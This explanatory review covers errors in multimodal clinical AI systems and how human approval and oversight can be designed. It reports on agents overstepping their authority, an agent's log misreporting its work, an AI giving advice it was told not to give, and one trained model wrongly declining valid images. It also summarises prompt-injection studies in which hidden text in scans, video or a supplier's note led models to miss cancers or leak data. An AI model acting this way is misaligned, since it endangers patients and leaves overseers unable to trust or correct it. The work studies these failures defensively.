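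Newer models handle blank images much better. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of their pictures with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a lesion, and each asked for a better image. But the instructions in that test offered this option, whereas Asadi and colleagues gave no instructions beyond the question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions rather than the models. If so, clinics could benefit, because they can write their own instructions.

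Models have more trouble detecting a wrong image of the expected type than a blank one. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten openly available models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of such inputs before training, and to between 3% and 18% afterwards. Blank images no longer caused errors, and most of the remaining errors came from genuine images of the expected type, which in the clinic might be a photo of another patient's pill box. The training also led one model to wrongly decline valid images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs.

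### When inputs disagree

A doctor who reads "lungs clear" beside an X-ray that shows fluid would normally question one or the other. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested models on such conflicts by having them classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal with the help of clinical text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when the text matched the X-ray. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When they instead swapped the X-ray and scored the answers against the original text, its accuracy was 82%.

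GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone. A system that relied entirely on the text would therefore get about 17% right when the text pointed to the wrong answer, and GPT-5's score was very close to that. GPT-5 is now an old model, and the forced choice between normal and abnormal gave it no way to report the conflict. But many systems that feed a decision into other software have the same restriction. If the only permitted outputs are "raise dose", "lower dose" and "no change", the clinic's system cannot report that the photo contradicts the record.

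One image can also distort how a model reads another. Besides its matching pairs, *Trick-or-Treat* contains 40 pairs in which the photograph shows something harmless that resembles a sign of disease, such as acne in place of chickenpox. The three models invented an important finding in 25% to 37.5% of these photographs when they saw them alone, and in 45% to 57.5% when they also saw an X-ray that suggested the disease. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when it saw only the photograph, but called it bruising when the X-ray suggested an injury. The increase for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues chose the look-alikes to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models read everyday photos.

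With the pill box, though, a note in the record that the patient "never misses a dose" could make the system more likely to read a blurred compartment as empty. Its report would then list the note and the photo as two pieces of evidence that agree, even though the note had influenced how the system read the photo.

### The wrong patient or the wrong examination

A model can read a medical image correctly and still cause harm if the image belongs to another patient. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites an estimate that 0.075% of radiography cases at one hospital, or about one in 1,300, were misfiled. Such errors can go unnoticed because radiologists generally confirm identity from the information attached to an image, which is wrong when the image is misfiled.

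An agent that gathers its own documents has more chances to mix them up. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six agents wrote entries in simulated radiology records. The test used only text, but any system that combines sources could make the same errors, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side because an outside letter named that side. Without extra safeguards, the agents made serious errors in 7% to 27% of their attempts, depending on the agent.

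In one case, a CT scan had revealed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had yet told the treating team. The report on a chest X-ray from the day before noted that a different finding had been passed on by telephone. The agent had read the right documents, but it tried to list that phone call under the CT scan, which could have suggested that the team already knew about the clot.

### Instructions hidden in images and on screens

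Once an image is in the same sequence as the user's request, the model can treat words in the image as instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which requires no access to the model, only the ability to alter material it will later process.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Without interference, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the lesions. When the accompanying text or an image contained planted instructions to overlook the lesions, they missed between 57% and 92%. Some of the planted text in the study's 594 attacks was too faint or small for a person to notice easily, so a doctor could look at the same scan and not know why the model had called it healthy.

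Misleading text in a video can also cause models to make mistakes. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 clips of surgery and similar procedures. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of the weakest, o4-mini-high, fell from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less. In a smaller test, false messages made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there.

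Companies have since replaced all the models in the oncology study and most of those in the surgical one, so current rates could be much lower. Screening incoming material may lower them further. But attackers can still try this method on any system that has to read text in images, including the clinic's, which must read the label on a pill box.

### Acting on what the system has read

People who receive advice from a decision-support system often have the image too, but as systems move closer to acting, they tend to stop passing it on. The clinic's system might turn the photo into the words "all doses taken", pass them to a second model that chooses the dose, and send the doctor an order with a one-line reason. If the reading is wrong, neither the second model nor the doctor can correct it from the text alone. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a study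 of AI agents that discuss medical cases, found that misreadings usually entered at the first reading step and often persisted through later ones. Adding reviewers after that step does little good unless they can check the original.

A system that operates software through the screen depends on images even when its task involves none. It takes a screenshot, a model decides where to click or what to type, the system sends that input, and the cycle repeats. If the model misreads a field, it may enter 6 mg instead of 5 mg, or press "sign and send" instead of "save draft". The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. If a colleague opens another patient's record, a click that was correct for the screenshot lands in the wrong chart. A clinic can avoid most of these mistakes by using a direct connection where the program offers one, so that the system requests a named patient's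 dose and receives a number.

Sound raises similar problems. If the patient phones instead of sending a photo, the system could transcribe "I haven't taken them" as "I have taken them", because the two differ by only a syllable. A doctor who gets only the transcript cannot check which he said.

### Requirements for systems with several inputs

The approval screen should show the source beside the proposed action. For the warfarin order, it should show the photo, large enough to make out the tablets, next to "raise dose to 6 mg". Some published designs do not go this far. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* proposes that one model classify a patient's photo of a drug reaction while another summarises the record, and that a clinician confirm or override the suggestion before anyone changes an allergy entry. It sensibly links the summary to the source record. The classification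 should be linked to the photo in the same way, because a clinician who sees only the label "mild rash" cannot tell whether the classifier got it right.

Before deployment, testers should remove, spoil and contradict each input in turn. Asadi and colleagues want tests with inputs removed to become routine for all multimodal systems. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedFork*, go further with a protocol that makes a fact or a field in a report missing, blurred or false partway through a consultation, and records whether the model asks the question that would expose the problem. They have not yet run it on any models. A version for the clinic could look like this:

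| Change to the input | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | A clear photo shows three days' tablets still in the box | Report the missed doses and leave the prescription alone |
| Missing | The photo fails to upload | Ask for it again |
| Unreadable | Glare covers the three compartments | Ask for another photo |
| Wrong image | The photo shows another patient's box, or last month's | Query the name or date |
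| Contradiction | The patient writes that he took every tablet, but the photo shows three left | Report the disagreement to the doctor |

In the last four rows, the system should place no order until someone resolves the problem. Testers should also include plenty of clear photos, because a system that always asks for another photo would be useless even though it would pass the tests for missing and unreadable photos.

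Finally, the system should confirm that all its inputs concern the same person and the right date. Simple rules can do some of this checking. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* describes earlier programs that compare the wording of a radiology report with the data attached to the examination and flag a mismatch in the patient's sex or the side of the body. But these rules fail when the attached data are wrong.

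An image may itself help show that it has been assigned to the wrong patient. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) trained a system to give photographs of the same eye similar embeddings. It raises an alert when a new photograph's embedding is far from those of the patient's earlier ones. When set to raise five false alerts per 1,000 correctly labelled images, the system missed between 0.4 and 9.3 of every 1,000 wrong assignments in three large collections. Experts who followed up its alerts found mislabelled images in all three.

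Even at that accuracy, people would need to check the system's alerts. If 0.075% of images were misfiled, as in the radiography estimate, a hospital with 100,000 images would have about 75 in the wrong record. The system would flag nearly all of them, along with about 500 correctly filed images. Staff could reasonably check these 575 or so images by hand, but they should not let the system move images between records on its own, because roughly seven out of eight of the moves would be mistakes.

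## Do people who must approve an AI system's actions catch its errors?

The most familiar safeguard for a system that can act is to require a person's approval before it does. At the warfarin clinic, this protects the patient only if the doctor notices that the system misread the photo. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that reviewers are not always as effective or consistent as assumed. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough.

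### Experiments before language models

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people did a task with different amounts of automation. Automation counted as greater if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. The experiments measured different things, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each one and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

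| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.509 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.337 | 9 |
| Situation awareness (the person's grasp of what is going on) | −0.294 | 11 |

More automation was associated with better results while the automation worked and worse results once it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

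Harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In experiments that compared these two levels of automation, tau for performance after a breakdown averaged −0.90, though this figure seems to rest on only two experiments. This is likely because people no longer have to keep track of the situation when the system chooses the action for them.

The experiments are only a rough guide to what happens in the clinic. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students. Also, when the automation broke down, it stopped and people had to do the task by hand, so they knew something was wrong, whereas a doctor who sees a plausible order for 6 mg gets no such warning.

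Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes experts less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different levels of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness improved and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

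In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis. Their most persuasive objection is that the software in the simulator never failed. It kept helping the crews deal with a failed valve in the plant. In the clinic, the equivalent would be a patient whose INR suddenly rose while the AI system reported everything correctly. More automation could well help the doctor then, but that is little evidence of whether she would notice if the system misread a photo.

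Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their values at the time. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

Despite the dispute, the 2014 result still holds for fairly simple tasks, mostly done by students. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the result also holds for experts in complex workplaces. Neither side studied people approving a language model's actions.

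### Would a person stop a dangerous command?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. In manual mode, the company's coding agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic planned to replace most of these prompts with an automated reviewer that allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and it compared the reviewer with manual approval.

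The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

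| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers caught about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The testers might have done better if the automated reviewer had first removed most of the prompts, leaving them a few to study.

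Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline would fit with clicking "approve" becoming a habit after dozens of harmless requests, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so differences between testers could explain part of the decline.

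The experiment is limited because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read the command, although these testers knew that someone was watching. The 89% figure is also hard to interpret without the rate at which harmless commands were blocked by mistake, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report that rate for this experiment, and it benefits commercially if customers let its agent run for longer.

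In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

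### What users do with real prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They could do so without being careless, because most commands are probably harmless, and someone who read every word might approve even more of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The difference may have several causes. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one technical command, and users may have already seen many prompts that day. But users who reject a plan may simply prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error. The contrast shows that the same people will disagree with an agent when they have a view on what it proposes, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

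Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A hospital that relies on approval should therefore find out whether its staff can turn off the prompts and how many have.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to assess how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

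This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not randomly assigned. Users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two groups for different reasons. If they flagged more harmless sessions in the group that used the automated reviewer, that group's percentage would be lower even if the reviewer prevented no more harm than manual approval.

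### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors learn to question a diagnosis and are responsible for the result, so they might be expected to catch more errors than software testers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

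Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. These scores include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

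AI advice can improve doctors' average accuracy and still lead some of them to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions on their own, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The study did not randomize the doctors to work with or without AI.

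When doctors were right and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source. Still, the result suggests that citations added to make outputs easier to check could also lead doctors to accept wrong answers.

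The format of AI advice may also affect whether people catch its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. The figure was between 25% and 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis, and between 63% and 80% for those who saw a ranked list of five, judged by the first item on the list.

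Showing the reasoning may not make people better at catching errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or a list (65% for the first item). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion might have reached the same conclusion alone, so *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see the AI's suggestions with ones in which they could not. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and a diagnostic assistant produced suggestions in all of them, whether or not it displayed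 them. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

That difference could be due to chance. Even so, the 38.8% means that doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently. An approver who tends to err on the same cases as the system will miss some of its errors even without automation bias. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. The study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

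Apart from some comparisons in the dermatology study, all of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and some gave doctors far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. They are therefore better evidence of how doctors respond to an error than of how often they would meet one. But the problem has not disappeared with newer models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, found that doctors scored 7.6 points higher when the advice came with accuracy ratings, which suggests that doctors without the ratings missed errors they could have caught.

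### Ignoring a correct warning

A doctor who distrusted all of an AI system's output would catch its errors but lose its benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

Clinics in Kenya provide a larger example with the usual roles reversed, where software checks the clinician's decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, describes the tool as a safety net. It shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice and red when the clinician should review the decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial of a version of the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much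 of Kenya's primary care.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, but the difference was not significant. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate slightly favoured the tool.

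The low uptake may be one reason the tool showed no clear benefit, though Agweyu and colleagues note that treatment failure was rarer than they expected, which made a modest effect hard to detect. The finding means that a hospital cannot fix automation bias in an approval step just by telling staff to be more sceptical, because staff need to reject wrong outputs more often than right ones.

### Mammography

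The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists based on that estimate, and marked suspicious areas for them.

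Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms did not increase, as 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct negative result in both groups. Cancers that emerged between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

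The trial measured the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. They probably dismissed many of its false marks, because otherwise false alarms should have risen. But screening still missed about one cancer in five, and the AI may have rated some of these as low risk before the radiologist missed them.

An earlier experiment on mammograms, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave much worse results. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures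 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

The two results are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers perform when the advice is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured performance across tens of thousands of ordinary cases. If very experienced readers were as accurate as in the experiment but saw a wrong suggestion only once in 100 mammograms, they would be right about 82% of the time overall and still miss more than half of the AI's errors.

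### What helps a reviewer catch errors?

The rarity of errors has two effects. Fewer errors reach the reviewer, but the reviewer gets used to approving. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warfarin clinic's system sends a doctor 10,000 orders:

| Situation | Wrong orders | Share the doctor catches | Wrong orders that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, alert doctor | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| Strong system, inattentive doctor | 50 | 10% | 45 |
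| Strong system after a faulty update, same doctor | 500 | 10% | 450 |

The second arrangement is safer than the first, but the doctor adds very little to its safety. If an update makes the system worse, she gives patients almost no protection. Average accuracy would not have revealed this in advance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, for example, doctors and students examined 21 images of eardrums with invented AI diagnoses, three of which were wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% without the diagnoses to 75% with them.

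Frequent errors do not necessarily keep people alert either. The Pakistani doctors missed errors even though half of the recommendations they received were wrong, perhaps because they were not told this during the session. People can also find rare problems. In the Swedish trial, only about seven or eight women in every 1,000 had cancer, but the AI directed the radiologists' attention to the mammograms that most needed it. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the dangerous command arrived in the same kind of prompt as all the harmless ones.

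Reviewers can't complete a check that takes longer than the time they have. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case. At that pace, one doctor would need more than 31 hours to review the warfarin clinic's 150 daily orders. At 20 seconds each, she could finish in 50 minutes, but she would have little chance to open the photo, compare it with the record and phone the patient. Ample time isn't enough, however, as the results from Pakistan also show. The Swedish arrangement reserved a second radiologist's time for the mammograms that the AI rated as riskier.

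A reviewer also needs evidence that does not depend on the system's interpretation. The Swedish radiologists could look at the mammogram itself. The sources in the dermatology study seemed to offer a similar check, but the system had chosen them, and a source can be genuine without supporting the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. But showing reviewers the evidence only makes it possible for them to catch an error, and does not ensure that they will. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had the images in front of them and still often followed the wrong suggestion.

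Experts are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss some. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that incorrect AI feedback lowered people's accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The people who gain most from AI may also struggle to correct it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

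Whether review helps depends on the reviewer's ability relative to the system's, and systems are improving quickly. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. An essay in JAMA, which Medical Economics reported on, argues that where AI is consistently better than doctors, it does better without them than with them.

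That argument is strongest when the doctor and the system have the same information. The clinic's doctor may be no better than the system at working out a dose from an INR, but she can phone the patient and ask whether he took his tablets.

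## How can human oversight be designed so that it works?

The doctor at the warfarin clinic will phone the patient only if something on her screen gives her a reason to and she has a few minutes to spare. The clinic controls both what the screen shows and how much time she has.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know what the file contains.

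Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests of this kind, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
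| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the gain from organising them better could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 cases with each of the fuller screens. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests, so they might be less alert.

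The evidence given to human overseers should come from software that records what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant read in an agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

Competent oversight includes knowing which check would expose a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of trouble. When they missed the faults, they were often still highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks. A doctor likewise relies on a generic check if she confirms that 6 mg is a normal dose of warfarin but doesn't ask whether the patient took his tablets.

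A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act lists such powers for people who oversee high-risk systems, including the power to override an output or stop the system. But formal authority does little if refusing takes much more work than approving. A doctor can approve an order with one click, but to reject it she has to phone the patient, work out a dose and write a note. If the clinic also judges her by how many orders she clears in an hour, it penalises her for being careful. The clinic could leave refused orders out of that count and let her pass a doubtful one to a colleague.

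### More actions than people can review

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take five hours. One person could review only 120 actions an hour, so the backlog would grow by 480 actions an hour.

Showing reviewers better evidence can add to their workload. At the median times above, reviewing 600 actions would take 2.7 hours with the screen that showed the least information and 5.5 hours with the one that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. The actual totals are probably higher, because a few long reviews raise the average above the median.

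In general,

reviewer-hours per hour = *N* × *s* × *t* / 3,600,

where *N* is the number of decisions put forward each hour, *s* is the share that people review, and *t* is the seconds each review takes. Approving whole plans lowers *N*, selecting cases lowers *s*, and reviewing in batches may lower *t*. Each saving gives up some protection.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts, so that one decision covers dozens of steps. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on a planning tool for programmers, cites a deployment of another tool in which engineers approved 82% of an agent's coding plans. That approval rate does not measure how carefully the engineers read the plans.

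The main weakness is that the agent can carry out a good plan badly. The clinic's system might propose to read the INR, check the photo, and raise the dose if the patient has taken his tablets. A doctor would be right to approve that plan, but the system could still misread the photo and send the wrong order. Participants in *Waypoint* sometimes put less effort into reviewing code because they assumed the agent had followed its plan.

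Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem when people reviewed finished work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and those who saw a flowchart of the process found the fewest errors. A later design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the results are tentative.

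A plan should therefore state its assumptions, and the agent should return to the reviewer when one turns out to be false. In the clinic, one assumption would be that the photo is clear enough to read.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If the doctor sees the INR, the record and the photo before the proposed dose, the proposal can't influence her first reading of the photo. If her reading and the proposal then disagree, she knows where to look more closely.

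There is little evidence for this design. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes forming a view first as part of well-judged reliance on AI, but presents this as a conceptual framework rather than a finding. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, doctors committed to an answer first, and the AI still led them to abandon some correct ones. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it can't show whether committing first made this less common.

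The design also saves hardly any time, because the doctor does the whole job herself. A clinic could find the time to use it for the riskiest orders and a small random share of the rest.

### Reviewing in batches

When actions can wait, a reviewer can handle many in one sitting instead of answering prompts all day. She may also notice patterns, such as the same glare in four patients' photos.

The closest evidence comes from a trial of delayed review, though it did not test batches specifically. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, with instructions to give no individual medical advice. It then sent a doctor its notes, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient, which the doctor could edit and approve later. Reviewing took about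 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the AI's cases. Under the same arrangement, it was right in 53.3% of cases handled by early-career doctors and 63.3% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The reviewing doctors contributed little to the accuracy of the AI's diagnoses. Their edits improved those diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and worsened them in 21.7%. The edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 17% to 20% of cases. Independent doctors rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases. The system also gave individual advice in 10% of its interviews, before any doctor had seen the case. The reviewers were new to this way of working, so practice might improve their results.

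Batch review works only for actions that can wait, and long batches may tire the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. An "approve all" button would make this problem worse.

### Reviewing only risky or uncertain cases

An organisation can also let routine actions through and have people review only those that look risky or for which the system's confidence is low. The Swedish mammography trial used a similar approach and found more cancers with less work.

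When people review only the actions a system marks as uncertain, the work saved depends on how well that uncertainty matches the system's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 600 actions at 30 seconds each, that is 2.0 reviewer-hours versus 1.5, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss.

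Mistakes that trigger no alarm never reach a person. The clinic's system may mistake glare for an empty compartment with high confidence, and so raise no alarm. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built traces where the contents of each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its alerts would miss the rest. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. For an agent that takes 600 actions an hour, that would be less than one action every 16 hours.

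Showing people every action that needs their review does not ensure that they decide well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In one group, a model approved eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. This cut the number of prompts by almost half, but people still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in a group that reviewed all 18 actions.

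### When the agent decides whether to ask

In many products, the agent chooses when to consult the user. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked the user overstepped less often, but that benchmark did not measure unnecessary questions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both overstepping and unnecessary questions. Ten models judged 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The models could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, and their majority view served as the reference.

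The models would have acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so some of these mismatches are differences of opinion rather than model errors.

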